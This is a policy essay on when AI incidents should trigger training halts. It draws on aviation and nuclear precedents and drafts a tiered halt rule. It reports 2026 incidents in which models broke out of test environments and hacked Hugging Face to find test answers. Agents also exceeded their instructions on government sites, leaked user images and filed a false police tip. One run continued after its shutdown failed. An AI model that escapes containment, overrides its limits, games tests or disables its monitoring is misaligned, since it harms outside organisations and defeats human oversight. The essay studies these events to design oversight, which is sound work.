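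A low severity threshold would have grounded the 737 MAX after its first crash, Lion Air's in 2018. That crash killed 189 people, well above the 50 casualties in California's SB 53. But at least five passenger plane crashes killed more than 50 people that year, and in most of the others investigators mainly blamed mistakes by the crew or the airline. A rule that grounded a model worldwide after 50 deaths would have halted five models that year, and most of those halts would have been false alarms. The Lion Air crash was different because of the discovery, within days, that software installed on every 737 MAX had pushed the plane's nose down, which could not have been inferred from the number of deaths.

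### Whether fixed levels did better than judgment

The FAA wrote numerical guidelines so that it would depend less on judgment. Before it had them, it based safety decisions about airliners in service mainly on engineers' judgment, according to the FAA's *PS AIR 25 05 R1*. A revised draft of the FAA's *TARAM Handbook*, which MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) announced, sets levels for the chance that a fault kills a given person on board:

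- Above one in 10 million per flight hour, the fault counts as a safety issue.
- Above one in a million, the FAA should consider urgent action and keep passenger flights to a minimum.
- Above one in 100,000, the plane should not carry passengers at all.

Under the draft, the expected number of deaths while airlines wait for a fix should normally stay below three, but the limit drops to one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic crash.

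Applying these levels to the FAA's own forecast would not have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018. If each plane flew about 3,500 hours a year, the forecast 15 crashes over the fleet's life would be roughly three per 100 million flight hours, far below the level for urgent action. Even if pilots were ten times as likely to respond wrongly, the risk would be below one in a million per flight hour. The fleet-wide total of 2,900 deaths was alarming, but the draft uses that total to decide whether a fault needs fixing, and the FAA already agreed that this one did.

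So the first failure was mainly in the inputs. In *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also found no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the risk figures should affect decisions. An engineer who was unsure whether one pilot in 100 or one in ten would fail had no rule for how cautious to be.

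After the second crash, officials would have done better to follow the numerical guideline. A preliminary estimate was 13 times above it, which supported a grounding, but they waited for more data. The delay caused no third crash, but with a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days, three more days of flying carried a risk of about 1.4%. The Transportation Department's inspector general later told the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and to review its numerical guidelines, according to HSToday.

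Judgment worked well in 2021 and 2024, when the harm was small but the pattern was suspicious. No casualty threshold high enough to be practical would have triggered a halt in either case. Judgment worked badly in Japan, where no official had to set a date or a condition for reopening the plants. Circuit breakers acted within seconds and treated everyone alike, but their designers set the level wrong several times, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Those mistakes were tolerable because a false alarm usually stopped trading for only minutes or hours. A fixed level for a months-long training halt would have to be right much sooner.

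### Where the comparison with AI fails

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) argues that aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms are good templates for AI because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason to take AI incidents as seriously as plane crashes. It doesn't show that the same kinds of halt would work for AI, because halts in those industries also depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

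Regulators in older industries could estimate how often things went wrong. The health agencies could divide six cases by the number of doses, and the FAA could divide crashes by flight hours. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how many times AI agents have had the chance to delete a hospital database, so if four such deletions happened in a year, a regulator couldn't tell whether the rate was one in a thousand opportunities or one in a billion.

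Ortega's proposal partly avoids this problem. Before release, a developer would have to set out a structured argument that its model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find software flaws, one amateur's success would count as an incident, and no failure rate would be needed. But his proposal covers only models that the public can already use, so an escape during internal testing would not count.

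The planes that the FAA grounded in 2024 all had the same type of door plug, so a fault in one was a good reason to check the others. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, so the comparison supports withdrawing a defective model. It gives much less support for halting training, because the next model will have new weights and may not share the fault. The drilling moratorium is a closer parallel to a training halt, since it stopped new wells and left existing ones running. The judge's objection to the moratorium would also apply to AI. A regulator that halted training at every company would have to explain why one company's incident showed that the others' unfinished models were dangerous.

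All these halts relied on an authority or exchange that already had the powers it needed and, usually, experienced staff. The FAA could ground a fleet in a day because it had certified the planes and knew which airlines flew them. No US agency has comparable power over frontier models. When the government wanted two of them withdrawn in June 2026, it had to use export controls.

Engineers can inspect a plane more reliably than researchers can inspect an AI model, and this difference is the hardest to remove. Engineers could see that the bolts were missing, replace them and be confident that the plug would hold. Ortega notes that researchers can't yet use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to reliably explain why it produced a particular output. After an incident, investigators therefore have to rely heavily on behavioral tests, and a model that passes may still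 fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

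## The AI halts of 2026 and how severe their causes were

Frontier developers have only a short record of halting their own work after an incident. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after models got out of a closed test environment, and in October Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the internet. Nobody has reported a death or an injury from the incidents that led to these halts.

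### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July largely to find answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the harm:

- The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one.
- They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform.
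- They copied some private test data into a public dataset.

OpenAI's customers lost no data in the break-in, and its products kept working. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services. Hugging Face's losses don't seem to be public. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

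OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three halts. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restarted this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve how models behave, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and gave no start date.

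The two-week pause almost certainly began in July, although OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The announcement described the two weeks in the past tense. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, dates the start to late July, and Condon also gives July. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had not yet begun.

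OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and also because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the break-in, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. According to Forlini, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so crossing a capability threshold could halt work on Astra even without an incident.

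The break-in is the likelier cause of the pause, because OpenAI reached its finding about Astra on 7 August, when a two-week pause that began in late July would have been well under way or over. However, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The announcement gave no criteria for ending the two-week pause. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It wanted "more evidence of alignment" (that its models behave as intended) before starting the largest run, but didn't specify how much.

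OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The delay to Astra can't have been very long, since OpenAI began releasing the model in early September (Fortune, 2026), about four weeks after the finding.

### The September escape and the second pause

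On 20 September an OpenAI agent working on an information-search task contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had not allowed the agent internet access. Nobody has reported any damage or exposed data. OpenAI rated the escape less severe than the earlier incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

On 25 September OpenAI announced a second pause. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and other public services continued as normal.

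Reports differ on the cause of the pause. Condon links it to incidents on US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. Kahn and TechSpot, citing OpenAI's technical report, link it to the escape of 20 September. The escape is the better explanation, because the government-site incidents dated from the summer and OpenAI's condition for restarting concerned the gap that the escape had exposed. The other disclosures may still have added to the pressure to stop.

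The incidents involving government sites also did little harm, as far as is known. Agents went beyond their instructions by gathering data from the Census Bureau and reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC said nobody had accessed nonpublic information. In June an agent got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about the incident until September.

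Two other reports are more worrying. Kahn writes that OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users in some incidents; the number is 53 according to a Fortune headline. He also reports that Transluce, an independent AI research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to that claim.

The second pause was shorter than the first. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted about six days if it began when it was announced, and at most eleven if it began on the day of the escape.

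OpenAI had promised to stay paused until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming. It then directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of their environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access during frontier training. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment work. OpenAI does not appear to have published the cost of this pause.

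### Anthropic's narrower halt

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

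Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This halt was much narrower than OpenAI's, because it cut the connection through which models under test could affect outsiders and did not itself stop any training.

Anthropic had been less willing than OpenAI to call for a training pause in the summer, although its own agents had broken into three organisations during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. However, 千龙网 reports that Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement learning environments, paused nonessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. The two companies had no common threshold for when an incident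 called for a halt, and they reached different answers.

### Scoring the incidents against three damage levels

The table compares the incidents with a threshold of one death, the AI Kill Switch Act's level for unintended conduct and the level in California's SB 53. It counts only reported harm.

| Incident | Known harm | One death | 10 deaths or $100 million | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
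|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Limited private data and credentials taken; $4 million to $15 million to investigate | No | Very unlikely | No |
| OpenAI agents on government sites, summer | No known access to confidential records | No | No | No |
| OpenAI escape, 20 September | None | No | No | No |
| Anthropic models on real websites | A false police tip; "minimal" impact overall | No | No | No |

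Only the financial losses leave any doubt. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If a rule added up losses across victims, 100 organisations would have to lose an average of $1 million each to reach $100 million, or $10 million each to reach $1 billion. Some victims may have spent that much on investigations and repairs, but an average that high seems unlikely because so many of the known incidents did no lasting damage.

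The total could pass $100 million more easily if it included OpenAI's own losses from delayed research. But the rule would then be circular, because a company that halted voluntarily would add to the damage figure that decides whether it has to halt. A threshold set in dollars should therefore exclude whatever the developer loses by halting.

A rule based on damage alone would not have triggered a halt in any of these cases, at any of the three levels. A lower threshold, perhaps a few million dollars, could have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The September escape caused no known damage, so only a trigger for near misses or loss of control could have covered it. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing might have ruled out both incidents.

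As in the hospital case, the amount of damage depended on luck. If an agent had really attacked a cryptocurrency exchange and succeeded, it could have stolen as much as $100 million within hours.

Neither pause looks like a false alarm, although someone who favours high thresholds could argue that the rule would have been right to stop nothing, since nobody got hurt. OpenAI's later findings are evidence against that argument. Its investigators found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in. Further training might have made the problem worse, which is a good reason to halt training and not only the test. During the second pause, the red-teaming agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about.

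The findings also support keeping public products running. In OpenAI's tests of how readily a model would attack infrastructure, the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A rule that shut down ChatGPT after the break-in would have hurt many customers while addressing much less of the danger.

### How much the companies' own choices prove

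OpenAI's decision to stop is evidence that the company had more to gain than to lose from a pause. It had reason to protect its own systems, since its agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Axios also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, a time when another public break-in could be very expensive.

A company bears only part of the harm to outsiders, so a pause may be worth more to the public than to the company. But the company also bears only part of the loss from delay, because users miss out on benefits too. The pauses are therefore better evidence that some halt was justified than that OpenAI chose the right length.

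OpenAI halted training twice in three months, kept its products running and released Astra between the two pauses. Supporters of low thresholds can cite this as evidence that the pauses caused little disruption. This is a good argument for short, partial halts at low levels of harm, but a much weaker one for a halt of several months, because nobody has yet observed how disruptive that would be.

Even short halts add up to a long delay if they happen often. Kahn reports that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. If 24 of them had each caused a separate two-week pause, training would have stopped for 48 weeks. A low threshold is practical only if the rule groups incidents with the same cause, or if most pauses last a few days. The problem will probably continue, since OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again.

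A more sceptical reading is that the pauses were a small sacrifice because most work continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* described the first pause as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Smaller-scale training continued throughout. OpenAI also decided when to stop, which work to stop and what would count as enough improvement to restart.

Outside reactions to the first pause were mixed. The technology site tbreak reported that one critic questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said that the details and follow-through mattered.

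The critic has a point about verification. In October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. No outside body appears to have decided whether OpenAI had met its own condition for restarting on 1 October.

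The US government showed no interest in ordering a halt itself. In the week of the second pause, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. But he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress because it was far ahead of China. The administration was willing to restrict particular models, as it had with Anthropic's in June, but not to slow development as a whole.

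Under an administration with that view, a law that merely allows an official to halt training would probably have changed nothing, whatever its threshold. The voluntary pauses therefore matter more than they would if a regulator were ready to act, but they are also fragile, because a company under more pressure from competitors could decide not to pause after the next escape.

### What the first pause left unfixed

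The September escape happened 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Kahn concludes that the earlier improvements were insufficient. That is clearly true of containment, because an agent again reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

However, monitoring had improved a great deal by September. Agents regained internet access on July 8, and the security alert that led OpenAI to them came on July 19. In September, an alert came within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Better monitoring may be one reason the second incident did so little harm.

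A very low threshold for stopping a run is of little use if the shutdown mechanism doesn't work. TechSpot reports that after the alert, the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. If this was such an alert, the run continued for about two hours too long.

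The two pauses also show why a resumption condition has to be specific. OpenAI red-teamed its research environments during both pauses but missed the gap the first time. A condition that only required "red-teaming" would have let the company restart both times. Before the second restart, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the boundaries, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A drafter could require that kind of test and have someone outside the company judge the result.

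### What a short halt by one company buys

Anthropic's later decision to delay training gives a rough measure of how much time one company's halt gains. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it can't be scored against a damage level.

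The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. It makes sense that the gain is much smaller than the delay, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and its competitors can keep training.

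At the same rate, OpenAI's two-week pause would have delayed dangerous capabilities by a day at most, and its September pause by less than a day. The comparison is rough because OpenAI paused a different stage of training and the two companies may not be equally close to those capabilities. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for a short pause by one company to delay them by even a week or two.

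A short halt by a single company is therefore nearly useless for giving society time to prepare, but a week can be enough to make real progress on repairing a fault. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many other organisations use, and corrected versions are now available. A drafter should therefore tie a short halt to a specific repair, and try to gain time only through halts that last much longer or cover several companies.

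## Drafting a rule with several levels and testing it on cases

A halt rule with a single threshold either stops development or does nothing. If the rule stops all frontier training after ten deaths, it does nothing after nine deaths or an alarming near miss, while a tenth death can trigger a halt costing $50 billion. A great deal then depends on whether investigators attribute one more death to an AI system. A rule with several levels attaches small consequences to small incidents, so less depends on each disputed death, and it gives officials a way to respond to near misses.

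The nuclear industry already rates events this way. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, uses a scale of seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale also covers damage to the barriers that contain radiation and to backup safety measures, so an event can get a rating even if it hurts nobody. A rating doesn't have to lead to an order, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, doesn't require plants to use the scale. A halt rule, however, has to specify an action for each level.

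### How one framework sorts AI incidents

The framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* is a useful starting point because it combines a severity scale with triggers that need no damage. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version. They reviewed the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the incident rules of fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and drew eight criteria from them. They then put the criteria in order and tested them on ten real incidents and some invented variants. In outline, an assessor does the following:

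1. Check that an AI system was part of the cause. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and gather more.
2. Check whether the rules exclude the field of use, such as military use.
3. Escalate at once if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Do the same if someone has stolen a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down.
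4. Look for related incidents and add up their harm. They must fall within about 30 days if they share a technical component, 60 days if they share a kind of use or an affected group, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour.
5. Rate each kind of harm on a five-level scale, and escalate at Level 4 or 5.
6. Escalate if the harm has reached two or more countries, or if it is spreading across borders and another country must act to contain it.
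7. Escalate if permanent harm in one country has consequences for others.
8. Send an alert after a near miss that would have reached Level 4, if other developers or countries could have the same fault.

Assessors discard an incident that meets none of these conditions.

Gomez and colleagues give three reasons for acting before anyone has confirmed harm in step 3. There is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a developer can discover that a thief has copied its weights but may never learn what the thief did with them. There is a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox without first assessing how severe the outbreak is.

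The severity scale in step 5 comes from MIT. MIT FutureTech, a research group there, gives these figures for three of its kinds of harm, two of which share a column because their figures are the same:

| Level | Physical harm | Property damage or direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
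| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

A halt rule shouldn't copy these figures. An incident reaches Level 4 at $100 million of damage but not at 99 deaths, even though those deaths equal $1.4 billion at the U.S. Department of Transportation's value per life. A loss of $50 billion falls between Levels 4 and 5. Level 4 also covers everything from about a hundred deaths to a million, which is far too wide for a single kind of order. These problems matter less in the framework, which leads to a request for international help, than they would in a rule that stops a company's work.

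### What the tests found

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of real people, including children, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
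| Chatbots contributed to psychosis, suicides and emotional dependence | Escalate | Deaths, and harm across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made fake news | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 harm from linked incidents |
| A linked network seeded the internet with falsehoods for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 harm |
| Researchers found an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
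| A coding agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly chose targets with AI and little human review | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI reportedly didn't tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

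The researchers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, so the tests are better evidence of where the framework is hard to apply than of whether its answers are right. None of the ten incidents set off an immediate trigger, the type that matters most for a halt rule. Those triggers applied only in invented variants, such as one in which a chatbot had helped the alleged ricin plotters. The real ricin case led Gomez and colleagues to ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases in which nobody yet knows whether AI was involved.

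The scope rule was also unclear. The framework's written criteria don't exclude any field of use, but the researchers discarded the military case, probably the most severe of the ten, because of a military exclusion.

The severity ratings were also inconsistent. The combined harm from the Grok images is rated Level 3 in the detailed results but Level 4 or 5 in the discussion. If one team can rate the same incident both ways, two regulators easily could. In this case the harm had spread to so many countries that the rating didn't affect the result, but in a halt rule it could determine whether a company stops training.

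From the tests and from their comparison of existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identify three designs that lead authorities to miss incidents or misjudge them:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** SB 53 ignores a theft of weights until someone is hurt, and by then it may be too late to contain the copies.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** One fake image does limited harm, but millions of them do a great deal. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the same weakness. It uses a language model to rate incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many of them.
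- **Using legal terms that nobody can test quickly.** Few engineers could decide within a day whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", as the EU AI Act requires. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable stand-ins in advance and trying them out on real incidents.

Adding up related incidents works only if the time limits are long enough. Investigators linked the incidents in the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, after a 90-day window would have closed. A halt rule should let investigators reopen a closed case when they find a connection.

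### A draft rule with three levels

The rule in the table is an illustration with invented numbers, and a legislature would have to justify its own. An incident reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's figures or triggers, but level three also requires an extra condition. "Essential services" are power, water, hospitals, emergency calls and payments.

| | Level one | Level two | Level three |
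|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The developer reports the incident and an outside investigator examines it | The developer stops training the model concerned and suspends the uses linked to the fault | All covered developers stop training frontier models, but existing models stay in service |
| Deaths | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Property destroyed or stolen | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Loss of an essential service | 10,000 people for 6 hours | 100,000 people for 24 hours | 5 million people for 7 days |
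| Triggers without damage | A near miss that could have reached level two; a model acting outside its permitted bounds | Expert help with a mass-casualty weapon; stolen weights that nobody has contained; a model that disables its monitoring, breaks into outside systems or resists a prompt shutdown | A model still running beyond anyone's control; the same level-two failure at two developers within 90 days |
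| Extra condition | None | None | Other developers' models probably share the danger |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable grounds for the first 14 days, then more likely than not | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Decision-maker | The developer, within 72 hours, or the regulator if the developer fails to report | The regulator | A minister, after advice from outside experts, with court review within 14 days |
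| Maximum length | 60 days for the investigation | 14 days, which the regulator can extend to 90 in total | 60 days, renewable only on new evidence |
| What ends it | The investigator publishes the cause | Outside testers can't reproduce the fault after a repair, or investigators find that the fault is not in the model | Each developer restarts when outside testers clear its models |

The same counting rules apply at every level:

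- A death counts if it probably would not have happened without the AI system's error or help. A user's foreseeable mistake doesn't break the link, and investigators may use statistical estimates for large groups.
- Ten permanent injuries count as one death.
- Incidents with the same cause within a year count as one incident.
- Lost revenue doesn't count, and neither does anything the developer loses by stopping.
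- Events in a test count only if their effects leave the test environment.

The thresholds for deaths and property rise tenfold from each level to the next, as severity does on the nuclear scale. Under the loss distribution assumed earlier (100 incidents a year of at least $1 million, and a tail exponent of 0.8), about nine incidents a year would cause losses of at least $20 million, 1.4 a year would cause at least $200 million, and one about every four years would cause at least $2 billion. Fewer incidents should reach the draft's property thresholds, because the distribution covers every kind of loss and the draft counts only destroyed or stolen property.

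The regulator must issue a level-two order once the conditions hold. At level three, the minister must either order the halt or publish reasons for refusing within seven days. A completely automatic halt would be hard to defend at this level, because deciding whether other companies' models share a danger requires judgment.

The most serious level is the slowest because stopping everyone's training doesn't contain an incident that is already under way. Level-two orders can restrict the faulty model on the first day, while the minister takes up to a week to decide whether unfinished models elsewhere pose the same danger.

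Ortega's proposal offers a less disruptive alternative to level three. A developer would report an incident within 24 hours, and a government agency would coordinate any emergency containment. After investigating, the agency could order all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures. Such an order is better than a halt if every developer can make the repair while training continues. Level three should be reserved for dangers that further training could make worse, or that nobody yet knows how to fix.

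### Running the draft on four invented cases

The table compares the draft's results with those that Gomez and colleagues' framework would probably give. That framework is used to decide whether other countries should get involved, so its results can reasonably differ from the draft's.

| Case | Draft rule | Gomez and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update costs $2 billion and kills nobody | Level one | Escalate |
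| An attack kills 12 people, and AI played a minor part | Level one | Discard |
| A thief copies a model's weights, with no harm yet | Level two | Escalate at once |
| A model disables its monitoring | Level two | Probably an alert |

**The faulty update.** An AI coding agent writes an update for a widely used security program and releases it without human review. Computers crash around the world, and airlines and shops lose $2 billion in sales. The crashes ruin $15 million of equipment. Card payments fail for three million people for nine hours.

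Nearly all of the $2 billion is lost revenue, which doesn't count, so the incident doesn't reach level three. The equipment loss is too small even for level one. The incident reaches level one only because of the payment failure, so the developer must report it but doesn't have to halt training or the agent. Letting training continue is right, since a bad update is weak evidence that the next model will be dangerous. It is more doubtful whether the agent should keep running, because it could send out another bad update for a different customer during the 60-day investigation.

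The remedy is to let the regulator, at level one, suspend one narrow use for seven days. In this case, the regulator would require human approval before any update from the agent goes out. The AI Kill Switch Act's milder steps, such as disabling a single capability, have the same purpose. Lowering the money threshold would be worse because it would stop training over a fault in how one company releases software.

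In one test case, extremists bomb a railway station and kill 12 people. They had used a chatbot to translate messages and look up train times. The attack would have happened without the chatbot, so none of the deaths count towards level two. On the first day, however, the police know only that the attackers used a chatbot. That is enough for reasonable suspicion, so a level-one report is triggered, which is sensible.

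The answer is less clear if the chatbot also helped the attackers fix a fault in the bomb. Suppose investigators think there is a 40% chance that the attack would have failed without this help. The draft's test is based on what probably would have happened, so it still counts no deaths. Weighting the deaths by that probability would give 4.8. Both results are below the ten needed for level two, but if the bomb had killed 30 people, the weighted count would be 12 and would reach level two, while the draft's test would still count none.

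A better amendment would apply when the model gave help that its safeguards should have blocked and anyone died in the attack. The developer would then have 14 days to close the gap in its safeguards or face a level-two order. The regulator can determine from the chat records in days whether the model gave such help, without estimating what the bombers could have worked out for themselves. The draft's existing weapons trigger doesn't cover this case, because an ordinary bomb is not usually a mass-casualty weapon like a nerve agent or a pathogen.

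**The stolen weights.** A thief copies the weights of a frontier model to servers abroad. The draft rule goes straight to level two and suspends customers' use of the model, which would do nothing about the thief's copy. The suspension could even help the thief, since companies that use the model to find and fix flaws in their software would lose access while the thief kept it.

The draft should therefore match the order to the weakness that the incident exposed. After a theft, customers would keep their access, but the developer would stop training on the systems that the thief got into. Otherwise the thief might return for the next, more capable model. Training could restart there once an outside team had tried to repeat the theft and failed. The regulator should also warn other developers and governments, because it can't recover the stolen copy and someone may soon misuse it.

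**The disabled monitor.** A model doing routine coding work inside the company switches off the program that records its actions. Nobody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues' immediate trigger for loss of control would not apply, because the engineers can still intervene by shutting the model down. They reached the same conclusion about the coding agent that attacked a programmer. The draft rule is stricter and stops the model's training for up to 14 days while investigators look for why it switched off the program.

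Whether that is right depends on what the model was doing. If an engineer asked it to speed up a slow computer, it might have closed the recording program along with ten others. Stopping training for every such case would cause frequent false alarms. The draft should require at least one further sign: the model had clear instructions to leave the monitor running, it hid what it had done, or it tried again after the engineers restored the monitor. Without any of these, the incident would stay at level one.

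If, within 90 days, a second developer's model did the same thing and hid it, the two incidents would meet one of level three's triggers. The minister would then have to decide whether other developers' models were likely to do it too. None of the four cases reaches level three by itself, so a drafter should also test the rule on a pair of incidents like these before relying on it.

### How such rules fail

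**No level-two order is ever issued.** Five years without one could mean that models are safe, that the threshold is too high, or that companies aren't reporting incidents. Level-one reports help distinguish between these explanations. If they describe many serious near misses, the threshold is probably too high. If there are hardly any reports although AI use is growing, the regulator should suspect that companies are hiding incidents and inspect their records.

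Each year, outside experts should test the rule on recent incidents and judge which ones should have led to a stop. If the rule missed several, the legislature should lower the damage threshold or add a trigger that doesn't require damage. The draft rule does fairly well on the OpenAI incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in would reach level two because the models got into another company's servers. The September escape would reach level two only if a failed automatic shutdown counted as resistance to shutdown. The rule should explicitly count it, since a run that continues for hours is dangerous whether the model resisted or the switch failed.

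**Developers reach a level every month.** Orders become routine, and most end with a finding that there was no wider danger. Under the earlier assumptions, if incidents doubled every year, losses would reach $200 million about 12 times a year after three years. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the number of reported incidents with moderate or high severity in several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

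*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rising incident count can reflect wider use or more press attention, not necessarily rising danger. Counts also lag behind events. For the 75 self-driving car incidents studied in the paper, the average reporting delay was 170 days.

They tried to correct for these problems with statistical models and concluded that the models were not reliable enough to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that a panel of experts use the corrected data to declare what phase a type of incident is in, much as health agencies do with epidemics. One phase is "rapid expansion", in which incidents grow faster than use. A halt rule could make a declaration of rapid expansion a reason to investigate a type of incident, even when each case is small.

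This requires a good measure of how much a system is used. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could use the miles driven in California. For deepfakes, they had to rely on a poor substitute, the number of people who had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Frontier developers know how many tasks their agents perform, so the law should make them report that number.

Some harms are always present. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger that applied whenever this harm existed would never switch off. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on an abnormal rise instead, as financial regulators do when fraud losses exceed the usual range. Developers should not set the usual range alone, because they could come to treat a high level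 of harm as normal.

**The parties dispute the figures for months.** The rule has this problem if an order begins long after the danger has passed, or if the regulator and the developer still have different death counts after 60 days. Provisional orders avoid the wait. Gomez and colleagues would start from the worst case consistent with the first reports and revise it later. Similarly, nuclear authorities may give an event a provisional rating shortly after it happens and then confirm or change it, according to the Hong Kong Observatory.

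Suppose the first estimate after an accident is between four and 15 deaths. Under the draft, the regulator can stop the model for 14 days because 15 is credible. If the regulator can't show by then that ten deaths are more likely than not, the order expires automatically, which protects the developer if an official never decides.

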